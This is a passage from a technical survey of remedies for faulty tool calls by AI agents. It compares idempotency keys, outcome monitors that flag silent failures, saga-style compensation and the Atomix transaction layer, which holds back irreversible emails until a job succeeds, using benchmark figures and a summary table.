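For services that don't offer keys, Li estimated the best result that any software on the agent's side could achieve. This hypothetical remedy had access to the hidden ledger and to requests still in progress, but it reached only 87% exactly-once success. It still produced duplicates in 105 episodes, and 95% of those were redeliveries of writes without keys. A version with access to the current state but not to requests in progress reached 80%.

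The 87% ceiling depends on how often LIMBO redelivers requests, so a company whose network rarely redelivers them could exceed it. Keys combined with the guard reached 99%, which no agent-side remedy could match under the same faults.

### Warnings about silent failures

Keys and checks help when the outcome of a write is uncertain, but not when a price lookup returns −$50 and the agent accepts it. *Outcome Monitors* tests software that looks for such results and warns the model.

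Panthi and Abdelfattah first had the software extract rules that always held in successful runs of other tasks. For example, a price is positive, a result repeats the customer number in the request, or a start date comes before an end date. The software extracted 15,041 rules from 400 ToolMaze tasks in under two seconds without calling a model.

If a later result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result unchanged and adds a short notice, which the agent may ignore. The notice identifies the problem and lists tools that might help, including the original tool and any substitutes.

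Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the monitor on 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults. Across four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, the share of completed tasks rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In matched runs, the notices turned 62 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures. MiniMax M3, tested separately, completed 20 of the 80 tasks with the monitor, up from 5 without it.

The measurable benefit came from the list of tools. A warning without the list did no better than no warning, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. A detailed description of the broken rule was not clearly better than a general caution. Ray and Goyal found a similar result in text-based games, where a list of valid commands helped far more than the location of the error.

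In simulated customer-service tasks, the monitor helped with some faults but not others. When an order had an impossible status, one DeepSeek model completed 6 of 50 tasks without the monitor and 20 with it. When the amounts in an order did not add up, it completed 35 with or without the monitor. In AppWorld's simulated everyday apps, it completed 25 of 32 tasks either way, because most of the faults didn't prevent the agent from finishing.

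The monitor also misses many errors that its rules don't cover. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested it on faults based on the silent failures that Wu documented, and the person who designed the faults did not know the monitor's rules. The monitor caught about 46% of them. It caught 25 of 30 faults with one model when a value in a structured result broke a rule, but only 6 of 27 when the error was inside plausible text. Task completion did not improve.

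False alarms were less of a problem. In 114 pairs of runs without faults, the agents completed 74 tasks with the monitor and 74 without it, although its notices rescued five tasks and caused five others to fail. In another comparison, the monitor added 7% to the cost of running the agent, while a second model that reviewed each call added 498% and helped less.

These notices can be risky for writes. If a charge succeeds but its receipt is missing a field, the list would include the charging tool itself, and calling it again could charge Acme twice. A safer list for a write would contain only tools that look up what happened. Panthi and Abdelfattah do not claim that the monitor is safe for irreversible actions. The monitor also can't detect a redelivered charge from its success message, because nothing in that message is wrong.

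### Undo and transactions

Another approach is to repair errors after they happen. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga splits a long job into smaller steps and pairs each with a compensating operation that can undo its effects. For Acme's charge, that operation would be a refund. The approach is uncommon in research on agents with lasting memory. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 of 435 works offer any way to roll back changes.

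Compensation does not erase the original action. Acme's bank statement still shows the charge, and the refund can itself time out. An email has no compensating operation. Once the recipient's mail server has accepted it, the sender cannot remove it from the inbox. Deleting it from the sent folder removes only the sender's copy, and sending a correction adds a second email but leaves the first in place.

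The alternative is to hold the email back until the rest of the job has succeeded. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine this with compensation. Their software sits between the agent and its tools and treats a group of actions as one transaction. If the job is to charge Acme, add a row to a ledger and email the finance team, it could work as follows:

1. The charge and the ledger entry run immediately, because the software can reverse them, and the agent receives the real results.
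2. The software holds the email and tells the agent that it is in a queue.
3. When every call has returned or been cancelled, the software closes the transaction to further actions.
4. It waits until the program coordinating the agents confirms that no earlier work on the same records is unfinished.
5. If all is well, it sends the email. If a step has failed, it refunds the charge, removes the ledger entry and discards the email.

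In one test, GPT-4.1 attempted 30 simulated retail tasks in which each call had a 30% chance of a fault. With Atomix, it completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or unrepaired changes. With six alternatives, including compensation alone, it completed between 0% and 7%. With a method that restored a saved checkpoint and continued from there, it completed 53%, but 30 tasks are too few to distinguish that result from Atomix's.

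An email test did separate them. Mohammadi and colleagues set up 500 cases in which something cancelled the job and the email should not have gone out:

| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly classified | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not get its perfect score by blocking everything. Two older transaction methods sent no unwanted emails either, but they needed more code for each tool. The fourth row shows how much the result depends on the developer classifying each tool correctly and routing every call through the software. *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly holds back irreversible actions until software has validated the whole job.

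Holding an email back stops an agent from announcing a job that then fails, but it doesn't prevent duplicates like those in LIMBO. When the software releases the email, the mail server can still time out, and without a key the software faces the same choice as the agent did. If a job ends with two emails, the first may go out and the second may fail permanently. No software on the agent's side can make the two succeed or fail together unless the mail services support it.

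Atomix's fourth step has a similar limit. The coordinating program records which calls it has made, but it can't detect whether a billing company is still processing one that timed out. If the program stopped waiting for a charge and sent a refund before the charge went through, there would be nothing to refund yet, and Acme would still be charged.

### Remedies compared

The measured effects come from different tests, so the sizes are not comparable between rows.

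| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Measured effect | Condition for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic retries after any temporary-looking error | Requests that never ran | Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50% in LIMBO | The call is a read, is idempotent or carries a key |
| Automatic retries after a refusal | Rate limits and brief overloads | Full successes rose from 21 to 46 of 48 for GPT-4o mini, with almost no change in LIMBO | The service refused the request before acting |
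| Advice in the prompt | Misread errors | Up to 8 points better in LIMBO, and −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 points in AgentFaultBench | The builder has tested the wording on the model in use |
| A check before each retry | Lost acknowledgements | Duplicates fell from 72–76% to 20% against blind retries, with little change for strong models | The read is up to date and the request is no longer in progress |
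| Li's guard | Several ambiguous faults | Success rose from 59% to 76% for the weakest model and fell from 79% to 76% for GPT-6 Sol | The model does not stop asking for help because of it |
| A tool for asking a person | Lasting obstacles and outcomes the agent can't check | Runs that used up their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7% among coding agents | The person can find out more than the agent and replies in time |
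| Waiting before the check | Late commits | 99% success with a short, known delay, and 84% after an hour's wait with a varying one | The service guarantees a limit on the delay |
| A key on every write | Lost acknowledgements, late commits and redelivery | Duplicates fell from 28% to 4% | The service honours keys, and the first request and every retry carry the same one |
| Outcome monitors | Silent failures | ToolMaze completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1% | The error breaks a known rule and another call can put it right |
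| Transactions that hold irreversible actions | Jobs that fail partway | 0 of 500 unwanted emails, compared with 400 for compensation alone | The developer has classified every tool correctly |
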